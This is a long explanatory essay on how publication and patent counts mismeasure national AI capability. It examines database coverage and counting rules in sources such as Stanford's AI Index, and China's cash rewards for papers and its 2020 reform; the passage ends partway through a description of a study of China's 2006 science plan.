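# Paper and patent counts as measures of national AI capability: how policy, rankings and publishers inflate them

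## From a count of papers to a claim about national power

China produced 17.8% of the world's research papers on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024, more than any other country, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. China also accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide that year. Governments and forecasters often use such figures to judge which country leads in AI.

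Readers can easily miss the step from publication and patent counts to a judgement about national power. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), the institute's summary for general readers, put China's lead in papers, citations and patents under the heading "China/US: The Lead Evaporates". The same paragraph reports that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals in March 2026. That figure is evidence about AI systems themselves and doesn't depend on the paper counts.

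The web page for the research chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) has a more careful heading, which puts China ahead in research and the United States ahead in "notable" models, those that the research group Epoch AI lists as significant advances. The web page lists 59 such models from the United States and 35 from China in 2025, while the full chapter lists 50 and 30. Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list, which may explain the difference. The full chapter also warns that the volume of papers does not measure their quality.

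### What the terms mean

A publication count is the number of papers that a bibliographic database assigns to a country in some period, or that number as a share of the world total. The database lists each paper with its authors, their affiliations and its citations. A citation is a reference in one paper to an earlier one, and analysts take frequent citation as a sign that other researchers found a paper useful. A patent is a temporary exclusive right to an invention, which a patent office grants after an examination. Offices also routinely publish applications without judging their merit, so "patents" in a news story can mean either applications or granted patents.

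National AI capability is a country's ability to build, run and use advanced AI systems, civilian or military. It can't be measured directly, so analysts use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Papers are a convenient proxy because they are mostly public, they go back decades, and almost every country produces some.

Counts also matter to AI industrial policy, the state funding, targets and rules meant to strengthen a country's AI research and industry. A ministry can cite a low count to argue for more money. It can also make a higher count the goal, which gives the people who write the papers a reason to care about the number.

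### Three meanings of inflation

Publication inflation is growth in the number of papers that exceeds growth in the research they report. People use the word for at least three different things, which a simple formula helps to separate. Write a country's count as

N = d × (p × R + F)

where R is the amount of research its scientists do, p is the number of papers they get out of each unit of research, and F is the number of papers with no real research behind them. The last term, d, is the ratio of papers that the database lists under the country to papers that its researchers in fact published. N can go up while R stands still, if any of p, F or d goes up.

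A rise in p means more papers that are real but of little value. The usual example is salami slicing, which means dividing one study into several minimal papers. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of scientific institutions, describes it as a visible symptom of hiring, promotion and funding based on numbers. Suppose a laboratory tests one method on three datasets and publishes three papers when one would have been enough. This triples the paper count for the study, even though every result is true.

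A rise in F means fraud. Some of it comes from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-grade papers, or places on their author lists. *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026) lists peer-review manipulation and fabricated editorial boards as other known practices. An author who secretly controls the reviewers, or a journal with invented editors, can publish a paper that no independent expert has read. Salami slicing is on the same list and is often grouped with fraud, but it needs a different remedy, because a government could catch every paper mill in the country without changing p.

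Changes in d have nothing to do with how researchers behave. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) put the world's AI papers at 200,000 for 2010 and about 496,000 for 2021. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put them at about 88,000 for 2010 and 242,000 for 2022. Neither new research nor new fraud can explain the drop of about 112,000 in the 2010 count, because that year was long over. According to a footnote, the data provider, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had changed its sources and method. The footnote describes the numbers as differing "slightly" from the previous year's, although the 2010 count fell by more than half. Each edition shows the number of papers growing two to three times. Someone who combined the later edition's 2010 figure with the earlier edition's 2021 figure would find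 growth of more than five times, roughly double what either edition shows.

These effects distort a ranking only when p, F or d differs between countries. If researchers in every country split each study in two, all the counts would double, but each country's share would stay the same. If two countries do equal amounts of research but laboratories in one publish three papers for every two in the other, the first country has 60% of their combined papers and appears 50% stronger.

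### Five premises

An argument from a high count to a capable country needs roughly the following premises, which the people who make the argument seldom spell out:

1. Databases record countries' papers completely and by one rule.
2. A paper stands for research done, and not for a reward collected.
3. Citations or patents correct what distortion remains.
4. Countries build capability from work that their researchers openly publish.
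5. Counts change before capability does.

In the formula, premise 1 means that d is close to one for every country, and premise 2 means that p is steady and F is small. Each of the five premises can fail while the others hold.

Premise 1 can fail even if every researcher is honest. Stanford HAI's 2023 edition, which drew partly on a Chinese catalogue and included papers in Chinese, gave China 39.8% of the world's AI journal articles for 2021. The 2026 edition uses a different database, OpenAlex, covers only papers in English, and gives the 17.8% above. The two shares cover different years and kinds of paper, so the change of database does not explain the whole drop. But 39.3% of the papers in the newer data have no known country, a jump that Stanford HAI thinks probably reflects changes in the database's records. Excluding those papers raises China's share to about 29%.

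A perfect database would not rescue premise 2. It would faithfully list every paper that somebody wrote for a bonus or a promotion.

Premise 3 is a fallback, since there would be nothing to correct if the first two held exactly. A defender of the counts can point out that Chinese papers also received 20.6% of all AI citations in 2024, the largest share of any country, which would be hard to explain if the papers were empty. This is a fair reply and a better argument than the bare count, but it assumes that citations are free of the pressures that distort the number of papers. *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* describes two practices that give reason to doubt this: citation cartels, whose members agree to cite one another, and coercive citation, where authors are pressured to add references they would not have chosen.

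The difficulty with premise 4 lies in AI development itself rather than in the papers. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 91.6% of the notable models of 2025 but only 11.5% of the 2024 AI papers whose authors' institutions are known. If a country's leading companies stopped publishing, its paper count would fall, perhaps in the same year that its AI systems improved most.

Premise 5 matters only to forecasts, which require the count to move before capability does. A claim that a country is strong today requires only that the two move together. Forecasters also have a practical problem, because papers take time to reach the databases. The edition that came out in April 2026 had notable models for 2025 but papers only up to 2024. Even if papers ran a full year ahead of capability, the count could still arrive too late to be a warning. Capability may also come first, if a country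 that already has rich AI companies can then afford more university laboratories.

How much these failures matter depends on the size of the gap that a count is supposed to prove. China has 74.2% of patent grants and the United States has 12.1%, so China would still lead even if the records contained many errors. But India's lead over the United States in papers, 7.6% to 7.3%, is almost meaningless when two in five papers are assigned to no country.

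The paper count is not a sound reason to conclude that China is very capable in AI, but the conclusion may still be true. China's 30 notable models in 2025 are better evidence for it than any number of papers.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Social scientists knew of the weak point in premise 2 long before anyone ranked countries by their AI papers. The best-known statement of it comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, worked on a study which found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in Britain and incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending in 1971, reasoning that if the relationship was stable, officials could control the money supply through interest rates alone.

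The relationship broke down within a couple of years. As Goodhart recalls in his memoir, *Whither Now?*, broad money (a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates implied. A narrower measure, which the Bank had not chosen as its main guide, behaved as before. Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had picked as its main guide. He turned this into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia: when a government relies on "a previously observed statistical regularity for control purposes, that regularity will collapse". The memoir traces the observation to his paper on Britain's troubles with the 1971 policy, which appeared in book form in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984).

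In Goodhart's explanation, no one set out to deceive the Bank. Under the new rules, banks competed for deposits by offering high interest. At the peak, some well-placed borrowers could arguably take out a loan, deposit the money straight back in a bank and make a profit. Each such loan added to the money supply without any extra trade or production. The old relationship had depended on habits that the new policy changed. Critics at the time blamed lax monetary policy instead, so the episode is not a clean test of Goodhart's law.

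The most quoted version is later and more sweeping: once people turn a measure into a target, it no longer measures well. It goes back to *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's commentary on the spread of auditing in British universities, a subject much closer to the counting of papers.

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, independently arrived at a similar law in the 1970s. The more people use a number to make social decisions, Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. This goes further than Goodhart's law by predicting damage to the work as well as to the statistic. Campbell took one example from Soviet industry, where factories with a target in tons made the largest nails they could, and factories with a target in units made the smallest. Salami slicing, in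 which researchers split one study into several papers, is a similar response to a target in units. Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts, which people distrusted despite elaborate precautions, with its census figures, which people trusted although there were few precautions. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while very little had until then depended on the census.

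Pressure on a measure can distort it in several ways, some of them innocent. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites research that distinguishes selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour. Selection occurs when a university promotes whoever has the most papers, which rewards some good scientists and some who split their work into many small papers. A ministry that pays for papers is intervening on the count directly, and may get more papers without more research. Adversarial behaviour includes buying a paper because one knows the rule. Selection alone can do a lot of harm. In an evolutionary model by Smaldino and McElreath, described in *Below the Surface*, laboratories that publish more spread their methods, and poor methods take over even though no one cheats on purpose.

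*Gaming the Metrics?* (2025), a study of suspicious publication patterns at universities, applies Goodhart's law to paper and citation counts. It argues that these counts stop being reliable indicators of research performance once universities tie them to rankings or national prestige. The warning is sound, but too strong as a general claim, because counts can become less reliable under such pressure without becoming useless. Goodhart's law gives no way to work out how much reliability is lost. That requires knowing what researchers in a particular country stood to gain from each extra paper, when the reward began, and what they published before and after.

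## How a paper is classified, counted and given a country

Decisions about what to count can alone more than double a country's share of AI papers. Stanford HAI puts China's share of the world total at 17.8% for 2024. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts it at 33.1% for the same year and nearly 36% for 2025. An analysis of Dimensions, a database owned by the research technology company Digital Science, implies about 41% for 2024. These figures measure different things, so they can differ this much without any of them being wrong.

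### What counts as an AI paper

Stanford HAI and Hung rely on OpenAlex, a free database that a nonprofit launched in 2022 and that aims to list as much as possible. Its main commercial rivals, Scopus and Web of Science, are more selective. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026) compared how many items OpenAlex and Scopus list for about 2,000 leading journals from 2020 to 2025 in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*. For the journal *Cancer Research*, OpenAlex has 48,362 items and Scopus has 2,562. They trace such gaps partly to conference abstracts and posters, which Scopus leaves out. OpenAlex sometimes has fewer items than Scopus. It lists only 91 under the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a leading AI journal, while Scopus lists 2,022.

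The next step is to pick out the AI papers. Stanford HAI starts with the papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science, then uses a program to search their titles and abstracts for some 2,400 AI topics, both by exact wording and by similar meaning. This yields about 258,000 papers for 2024, or 41% of all computer science papers. A hospital team's paper on training a neural network to read X-rays would be left out if OpenAlex filed it under medicine. Stanford HAI acknowledges in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) that this rule may undercount AI papers.

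Hung uses data from OECD.ai, the AI observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. OECD.ai includes a paper if OpenAlex tags it as "AI" or "machine learning". It includes papers on computer vision or speech recognition only if they also have one of those two tags.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which used to supply Stanford HAI's paper counts, uses a third method in its Country Activity Tracker. According to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes the data, CSET trained its models to recognise AI papers using the subject tags on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers openly. The models need an English title or abstract, so they miss research that appears only in another language. Many Chinese journals are also absent from the underlying sources. Six months earlier,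 Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described the same tracker as covering "English- and Chinese-language" publications. Both descriptions can be true, since many Chinese papers have an English abstract, but the earlier one implies far better coverage of China.

These choices greatly change the totals. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), Digital Science's press release on the Dimensions analysis, gives 60,000 AI papers worldwide for 2024, less than a quarter of Stanford HAI's total. *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (Yicai Global, 2025) reports a much higher count from a white paper by Fudan University, together with a Shanghai research institute and a unit of the publisher Springer Nature. The white paper counts 273,900 AI papers in 2024 from China alone, more than Stanford HAI counts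 for the whole world. It puts China's share at 29%, which implies a world total of about 944,000.

The number of AI papers a country publishes means little unless we know how "AI paper" was defined. A country's share of the world total depends less on the definition, because a wider definition adds papers to every country. Shares still change if countries specialise, for instance if one country's researchers mostly apply AI in medicine and another's mostly work on algorithms.

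### One paper, two counting rules

Many papers have authors in several countries, and there are two common ways to assign the credit. Hung gives the example of a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France. Full counting gives each country one credit, so this paper adds three credits to the world total. The fractional counting that OECD.ai uses gives the United States 4/6 of a credit, China 1/6 and France 1/6, so the paper adds only one. Another version of fractional counting splits the credit equally between countries, giving each a third. If an author has posts in both Boston and Beijing, the author-based split depends on how OpenAlex records them.

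Stanford HAI and CSET use full counting. Stanford HAI's published shares still add up to exactly 100%, including the share for papers with no known country, so they must be shares of all credits rather than of all papers.

Suppose country A publishes 100 papers and country B publishes 50. Both totals include the same 20 papers, which have one author from each country, so there are 130 different papers.

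| Way of stating A's share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers with an author in A | 100 / 130 | 76.9% |
| Share of all full credits | 100 / 150 | 66.7% |
| Share under fractional counting | 90 / 130 | 69.2% |

Fractional counting gives A a slightly larger share of the credits than full counting does, because joint work makes up a fifth of A's papers and two fifths of B's. China is probably in A's position, because Ellis reports that it relies less on collaboration in AI research than the United States, Britain or the European Union, although it is the top partner of all three. Hung's fractional counting should therefore raise China's share a little compared with Stanford HAI's method. In this example the change is under three percentage points, so the counting rule is unlikely to explain a gap between 18% and 36%.

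### Papers without a country

Most of that gap comes from papers that the database can't assign to a country. OpenAlex assigns a country to a paper based on its authors' institutions. If OpenAlex can't identify any institution in the record, Stanford HAI lists the paper under "Unknown" but keeps it in the total. The unknown share rose from 20.65% in the 2025 edition, which covers papers up to 2023, to 39.25% in the 2026 edition, which covers papers up to 2024.

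Every paper whose country is unknown lowers every country's published share. Dividing each share by the share of papers that have a known country removes this effect. The earlier figure of about 29% for China in 2024 comes from 17.76% / (100% − 39.25%) = 29.2%.

| | 2023, published | 2023, known only | 2024, published | 2024, known only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.20% | 29.2% | 17.76% | 29.2% |
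| Europe | 15.22% | 19.2% | 11.05% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.22% | 11.6% | 7.55% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.20% | 11.6% | 7.29% | 12.0% |

China's share is the same in both editions once papers of unknown country are excluded, although the published figures show it falling by more than five percentage points in a year. The same correction turns the published declines for India and the United States into slight gains.

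The correction assumes that the missing papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest. There are several reasons to doubt this, one being that the share of papers with missing affiliations depends heavily on where the records come from. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) uses about two million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research, matched to OpenAlex. Only 2.8% of the first authors had no institution listed. Most AI papers are outside such archives. According to Lovakov and Sterligov, some publishers don't share affiliations through Crossref, the registry publishers use to exchange data about papers, so OpenAlex has to collect them from the publishers' web pages. About 40% of the 2025 journal articles outside PubMed depend on data from web pages.

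The losses therefore differ by publisher. Lovakov and Sterligov compared how many papers OpenAlex and Scopus link to each of 200 German institutions, using 630 journals for which the two databases list nearly the same number of papers. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links overall. The shortfall was 26% for the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and 9.2% for Elsevier, while for the Association for Computing Machinery OpenAlex had slightly more links. If Chinese and American researchers favour different publishers, the two countries' counts will omit different shares of their papers.

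New authors are another likely source of bias. When a paper states no affiliation, OpenAlex can sometimes infer one from the author's recent work, but Stanford HAI lists a short publication record as one reason this fails. Countries with many first-time authors would then lose more papers. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found missing data led to a notable under-representation of Chinese institutions. If that also holds for AI, the 29% figure for China is too low.

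In Stanford HAI's figures, universities accounted for 84.5% of Chinese AI papers with a known affiliation in 2023 and 54.7% in 2024. The American share fell from 75.6% to 50.9%. Universities' share can't really have fallen that much in one year. Either most of the affiliations that disappeared from OpenAlex were those of universities, or the database changed how it sorts institutions. If mostly university affiliations disappeared, the papers that still have a country are not a random sample, and the identical 29.2% in both years is partly a coincidence.

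In 2024, the United States would draw level with China only if its share of the papers with no known country exceeded China's by 27 percentage points. Among papers with a known country, China leads by 17 points. If 10% of the unknown papers were Chinese, 37% would have to be American, three times the American share of the known papers, which is very unlikely. But the United States would overtake India if its share of the unknown papers were just 0.7 points higher than India's, which could easily be the case.

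China's exact share is also uncertain. It is 25.6% if 20% of the papers with no known country are Chinese, and 33.5% if 40% are.

### Why the estimates run from 18% to 41%

Hung's shares cover only papers with a known affiliation, which are about 51% of the AI papers in OpenAlex. This explains most of the gap of about 18 percentage points between Stanford HAI's 17.8% and Hung's 35.9%, because removing papers with no known affiliation from Stanford HAI's data adds 11.5 points. The corrected share, 29.2%, is still 3.9 points below Hung's figure for the same year, 33.1%, because of some mixture of differences in the definition of AI, the counting rule and the date each team copied the database. The remaining 2.8 points are the change in Hung's series from 2024 to 2025, and the 2025 data were still incomplete.

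The Dimensions figure is harder to analyze because Digital Science's press release explains neither what counts as AI nor how the analysis credits joint papers. *Science* magazine's news story, quoted in the blog post *China tops the world in artificial intelligence publications, database analysis reveals. Really!* (2025), gives 23,695 Chinese papers out of "more than 57,000" in 2024, or at most 41.6%. With the press release's rounder total of 60,000, the share would be 39.5%. If the analysis used full counting, 41% is the share of papers with at least one Chinese author, and other countries' shares would overlap with it. The small world total suggests a narrow definition of AI, and China may simply be stronger in the papers that meet it.

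Stanford HAI and Hung both use OpenAlex, so a fault in that database would affect both estimates, and their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate databases. Dimensions and the Fudan white paper are therefore more useful as a check, even though less is known about their methods.

### A fall in China's share that may not have happened

Changes in a database's coverage over time can also create false trends. In Hung's series, China's share of AI papers climbs from 4.9% in 2000 to 28.7% in 2010, drops to 17.0% in 2015 and then rises again. Hung uses a statistical test to date a break in the series to 2012, and notes that this coincides with the breakthrough in deep learning and with growing Chinese investment in AI. Neither would obviously explain a fall in China's share.

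Zheng and colleagues found a similar hump in OpenAlex for Chinese papers in all fields. OpenAlex shows China publishing about as many English-language papers as the United States in 2011 and far fewer by 2016, while Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth over the same years. They first tested whether OpenAlex had wrongly placed foreign institutions in China. They checked the 50 largest of the 301 institutions that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016, and all 50 were Chinese.

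The researchers then found that more than 4,500 journals in the 2011 data were missing from the 2016 data. Of the papers in those journals, 92% came from the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest bibliographic database. CNKI supplied 60% to 70% of China's papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011 and almost none by 2016. When the researchers removed CNKI's papers, the hump disappeared. They suspect that CNKI had restricted access from abroad, which would have stopped OpenAlex or its predecessor from collecting the records.

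OpenAlex had labelled these papers as English because it detects the language from the title and abstract, and CNKI provides both in English. When Zheng and colleagues read a sample of the papers, 99% were in Chinese. Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues (2024), in *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses*, also call for better language detection.

Zheng and colleagues didn't examine AI papers separately, so the link to Hung's series is an inference. It is a strong one because the database is the same and Hung's figures for China reach their lowest point in 2016, just when the CNKI papers run out. Since shares have to add up to 100%, a large influx of Chinese papers would lower the US share, and their disappearance would raise it. The rise in the US share from 14.9% in 2010 to 18.5% in 2020 may therefore be partly a side effect of missing Chinese journals.

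### Rankings, ratios and trends

China leads the United States in all three sources. It has 2.4 times as many papers in Stanford HAI's data for 2024, 3.7 times as many in the Dimensions analysis, and 3.0 times the American share in Hung's data for 2025. Removing papers of unknown country from Stanford HAI's data doesn't change the ratio, because it raises both countries' shares by the same factor. With those papers removed, the American share is 11% to 12% in all three sources. They differ mostly in how much of the remainder is Chinese.

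Whether China publishes more than the West combined depends on the source. In the Dimensions analysis, China has 23,695 papers, against 19,180 for the United States, Britain and the European Union together. If that combined total counts joint papers twice, China's real lead is even larger. In Stanford HAI's corrected data, China's share is 29.2%, just below the 30.2% for the United States and Europe together. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Stanford HAI defines Europe more broadly and its full counting method counts papers written jointly by Americans and Europeans more than once.

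India's position is less secure. It is narrowly ahead of the United States in Stanford HAI's data for 2024 but behind in Hung's for 2025, with 9.8% to the United States' 12.0%. A ministry that wanted to announce that India had overtaken the United States could cite Stanford HAI's data and leave out Hung's.

Differences in classification and counting distort trends most, and forecasters need trends more than anything else. Stanford HAI and Hung use the same database, but from 2023 to 2024 China's share stays at 29.2% in Stanford HAI's corrected figures and rises from 29.6% to 33.1% in Hung's. The date at which China took the lead is also uncertain. Hung has China overtaking the United States between 2005 and 2006, when most of China's papers in OpenAlex came from CNKI, while the Fudan white paper puts China in first place only from 2018.

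## State plans and rewards for papers in China

Premise 2 requires that paper counts reflect research done rather than rewards for publishing, which is hard to establish for China. Since the 1990s, Chinese scientists' degrees, jobs, promotions and bonuses have often depended on publishing in journals on a particular list. But China also spent far more on research in those years, so many of the extra papers must report extra research.

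### From the national plan to the individual paper

In January 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for science and technology up to 2020. It named 11 key areas with 68 priority topics, as well as 16 large special projects and four major research programmes on subjects such as proteins and nanotechnology. One of its numerical goals was for China to rank among the top five countries in citations of its international papers by 2020. *The rise of China in academic research*, a European Central Bank working paper by Cozariuc, Laeven and Popov, reports that Chinese spending on research and development then almost doubled by 2010. By 2020 it had reached about $378 billion a year, or 2.4% of GDP.

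The State Council's 2017 AI development plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its best-known numerical targets were for the size of the AI industry, not for papers. But Chinese scientists in every field already had strong reasons to publish.

Researchers' reasons to publish came mostly from their universities, which were competing for state money. Project 211, which began in 1995, gave extra funds to about 100 universities, and Project 985, which began in 1998, gave still more to 39 of them. A third programme, Double First-Class, followed. By 2015 the universities in the first two programmes had an average budget of $113 million, about twelve times the average for the rest. *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) reports that the number of international publications was a key requirement for admission to the three programmes.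 Universities that wanted the money therefore demanded papers from their staff and students.

Universities mostly counted papers in the Science Citation Index (SCI), a selective list of journals in the Web of Science database. The physics department of Nanjing University started paying for such papers around 1990, at $25 each. Nanjing then published more of them than any other Chinese university for seven years in a row, and other universities copied its rules. One reason was that many Chinese scholars thought counting papers was fairer than peer review, which they believed favoured senior and well-connected people. According to Shu and colleagues, SCI papers became mandatory for doctoral degrees, hiring, promotion and grant applications.

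### What a paper was worth

*Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) examines 168 policies that 100 Chinese universities issued between 1999 and 2016 to reward papers in natural science, engineering and medicine. The reward for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000, depending on the university and the journal. The researchers compared the policies by calculating what each would pay for a paper in certain well-known journals.

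| Journal | Average reward, 2008 | Average reward, 2016 | Project 985 universities, 2016 | Universities outside both projects, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | $26,212 | $43,783 | $38,846 | $63,187 |
| *PNAS* | $3,156 | $3,513 | $2,704 | $5,488 |
| *PLOS One* | $1,096 | $984 | $401 | $1,661 |
| *LIBRI*, a low-ranked library science journal | $650 | $484 | $216 | $642 |

These were large sums for their recipients. Quan and colleagues cite a 2012 international comparison in which Chinese professors earned an average of about $8,600 a year and new professors had a basic salary of about $3,100. The average reward for a paper in *PLOS One*, which accepts a very large number of papers, was nearly a third of that basic salary. The salary figures are adjusted for China's lower prices and the rewards are not, so the comparison understates the rewards' relative size. On the other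 hand, the salary figures are several years older than the rewards.

The reward rules affected what people wrote. Of the 168 policies, 118 paid only the first author. Under those policies, three colleagues who published one paper together would earn one reward, but if they split the study into three papers, each could be first author once and be paid. Another 31 policies paid the same amount for any paper in the index, so a paper written quickly earned as much as one that took longer.

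One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and collected more than half of the cash rewards the university paid between 2004 and 2009. The professor's laboratory kept finding new crystal structures and reporting them to the same journal. Nothing in the account suggests that the results were false. In the formula N = d × (p × R + F), this is a very high p, meaning many papers from each unit of research, which can produce such a count without fraud.

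The best-funded universities had begun to move away from such rules well before the government intervened. In 2002 Zhejiang University paid $525 for a paper in any of four library science journals in the comparison. By 2015 it paid nothing for these papers, while its reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* had risen from $6,000 to $45,000. Less prestigious universities still wanted large numbers of papers, and some raised their payments for those in low-ranked journals. As the table shows, they paid about four times as much as the Project 985 universities for a paper in *PLOS One*. Because 1,124 universities were outside the two projects and only 112 were inside them, an average that weights every sampled university equally can hide how common the old incentive still was.

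Quan and colleagues credit the rewards with much of the growth in Chinese publications, but they did not test whether universities that paid more also published more. Their sample includes only policies they could find, and its less prestigious universities published about twice as many papers as was typical for such universities. None of the journals for which they report reward amounts is a computer science journal, so the study does not directly show how much universities paid for an AI paper.

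Their background figures also complicate the idea that rewards simply inflated the count. From 1995 to 2013 China's annual spending on research and development rose 34-fold, from $5.2 billion to $177.7 billion, while its papers in Web of Science rose almost 18-fold, from 13,134 to 232,070. Papers per million dollars therefore fell from 2.5 to 1.3. This fall doesn't rule out publication inflation, because spending is a poor measure of research. The figures ignore rising prices and wages and include product development by companies, which seldom leads to a paper. Still, anyone who attributes most of the growth in papers to bonuses has to account for the effect of the additional spending.

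### The 2020 order

The government had tried several times to reduce the role of SCI papers. In 2018 three ministries and two national academies told universities not to misuse counts of papers, titles and awards, but Shu and colleagues saw no significant change afterwards. The pandemic made the issue more urgent. Early in 2020 Chinese researchers published evidence in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the new coronavirus spread between people, and local health workers learned of it from the journal rather than from their colleagues. Many people in China were furious that the researchers had apparently put an international publication first.

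In February 2020 the science and education ministries issued two documents, usually treated as a single order. *The End of Publish or Perish* (Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, 2020) describes their main rules. Institutions may no longer set targets for SCI papers or pay researchers for publishing them. They may not use the number of SCI papers as the main criterion for degrees, jobs, promotions, prizes or funding. In applied science, papers are no longer a key indicator. In basic science, researchers submit at most five "representative" papers, and those who want national grants or awards must have published a third of them in Chinese journals.

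Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) reports that the order gave research-intensive universities until 31 July to revise their rules, and that an institution that kept paying for SCI papers would lose funding for special projects. But the ministries did not explain what should replace paper counts. All 31 provincial-level governments responded within a year. Sixteen wrote their own documents, none of which offered an alternative to the SCI, and the rest forwarded the ministries' texts.

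Shu and colleagues describe universities that got around the ban on cash rewards by giving each SCI paper a score and converting the year's total into salary. If a paper earns 100 points worth 100 yuan each, its author has the same incentive as with a 10,000 yuan bonus. It isn't clear how common this is, because the article names no universities and its only source for the practice is the 2017 study of cash rewards, which came out before the ban. The article has firmer evidence that the education ministry was inconsistent, since the ministry kept promoting Double First-Class, which uses Web of Science indicators to select universities. A university president who told staff to stop counting papers would have put the program's funding at risk.

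Other changes look more substantial. In 2020 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, began to limit applicants to five representative papers, with no citation scores. *Funding focus moving away from journal fees* (Li, 2026), in the state-owned newspaper *China Daily*, reports that Tsinghua University now asks its academics for up to five works, which can include books and patents. Fudan University has a programme that supports some basic research for more than ten years, with talks and informal meetings instead of evaluations. A five-paper limit removes the reward for a sixth paper, at least in that application, so it reduces the incentive to split a study into several papers, but it changes little for a doctoral student who needs only one.

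China's output did not fall after the order, though many people had expected it to. The Max Planck Institute's paper predicted a considerable drop in submissions to SCI journals, especially of low-quality "filler" papers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How China's New Policy May Change Researchers' Publishing Behavior* (2020) predicted that senior professors would spend longer on better work. Chinese researchers published a record 590,649 papers in Web of Science in 2020, but many of these must have been finished or under review before the order. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) finds that China's output in Scopus rose from about 604,000 publications in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, an increase of 117%. The paper gives the figure as 54%, which is the increase as a share of the 2025 total.

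The order may still have had some effect, because output might have grown even faster without it. Nature Index gives about 120,000 Chinese papers in SCI journals in 2009 and 450,000 in 2019, which is growth of 14% a year. The Scopus figures imply 12% a year from 2018 to 2025. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the difference is small, the databases differ, and percentage growth usually slows as a total gets larger. No study seems to have isolated the order's effect. That would be hard to do, because the order applied to the whole country at once, in the same months as a pandemic that changed researchers' work everywhere. Comparing universities that dropped their rewards early with those that dropped them late might work.

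*China's promised research reform 'little more than PR exercise'*, in Times Higher Education, gives the harshest verdict. The growth in output is consistent with that verdict but doesn't prove it, since the order was meant to produce better papers, not necessarily fewer. Citations give some support to the more hopeful view. In 2018, papers with only Chinese authors received 15% fewer citations than the world average for their field and year, and by 2025 they were roughly at the average. If the additional papers had been mostly worthless, their citation rate relative to the world average should have fallen, unless Chinese authors were also citing one another more.

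### The rule on domestic journals

The government's newer rules deal more with where researchers publish than with how much. According to Li, the National Natural Science Foundation now requires that at least 20% of the representative papers from every project funded since 2025 appear in domestic journals, or one paper in a set of five. The 2020 order was stricter, requiring one third.

Ghildiyal, Zhang and colleagues, who work for or advise companies that sell publishing services, write that Chinese policy discussions mention putting a much larger share, 20% to 50% of all nationally funded output, in Chinese-owned journals. The state has also committed 1.2 billion yuan from 2024 to 2028 to a programme that funds such journals and had selected 120 new titles by the end of 2025. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has stopped paying publication fees for 30 expensive international journals.

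These rules could change China's paper count without changing its research. Stanford HAI counts only papers in English, so it leaves out a paper that is published in a Chinese-language journal instead of an international one. In the formula, this lowers d, the ratio of papers listed to papers published. But the count could also rise, because there are 120 new journals to fill and most of them are reportedly in English.

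The move to domestic journals may also not end the practice of judging a paper by where it appears. In 2020 some Chinese researchers feared that a domestic list would simply replace the SCI in this role. At least two new Chinese journal rankings came out in 2026, one of which sorts 12,710 journals into four grades. Either can affect careers without becoming official, because a promotion committee without time to read the papers can use any ranking.

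### What the 2006 plan achieved in leading journals

Critics of China's system have long argued that state targets produce more papers but little else. Cozariuc and colleagues looked for effects of the 2006 plan in leading journals, where writing more papers should do little by itself to get an author published. They ranked the leading journals in six fields and kept the 40 long-established ones, including *Cell*, *The Lancet* and *Physical Review Letters*, which together published 327,628 articles from 2000 to 2022. They divided credit for each article among its authors, a method called fractional counting.

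The researchers used difference-in-differences, which estimates a policy's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The plan prioritized physics, chemistry, biology and medicine over mathematics and economics. The researchers first measured how much more China's output grew in the four priority fields than in the other two. They then subtracted the same difference for other countries, so that a worldwide boom in biology, for example, would not count as an effect of the plan.

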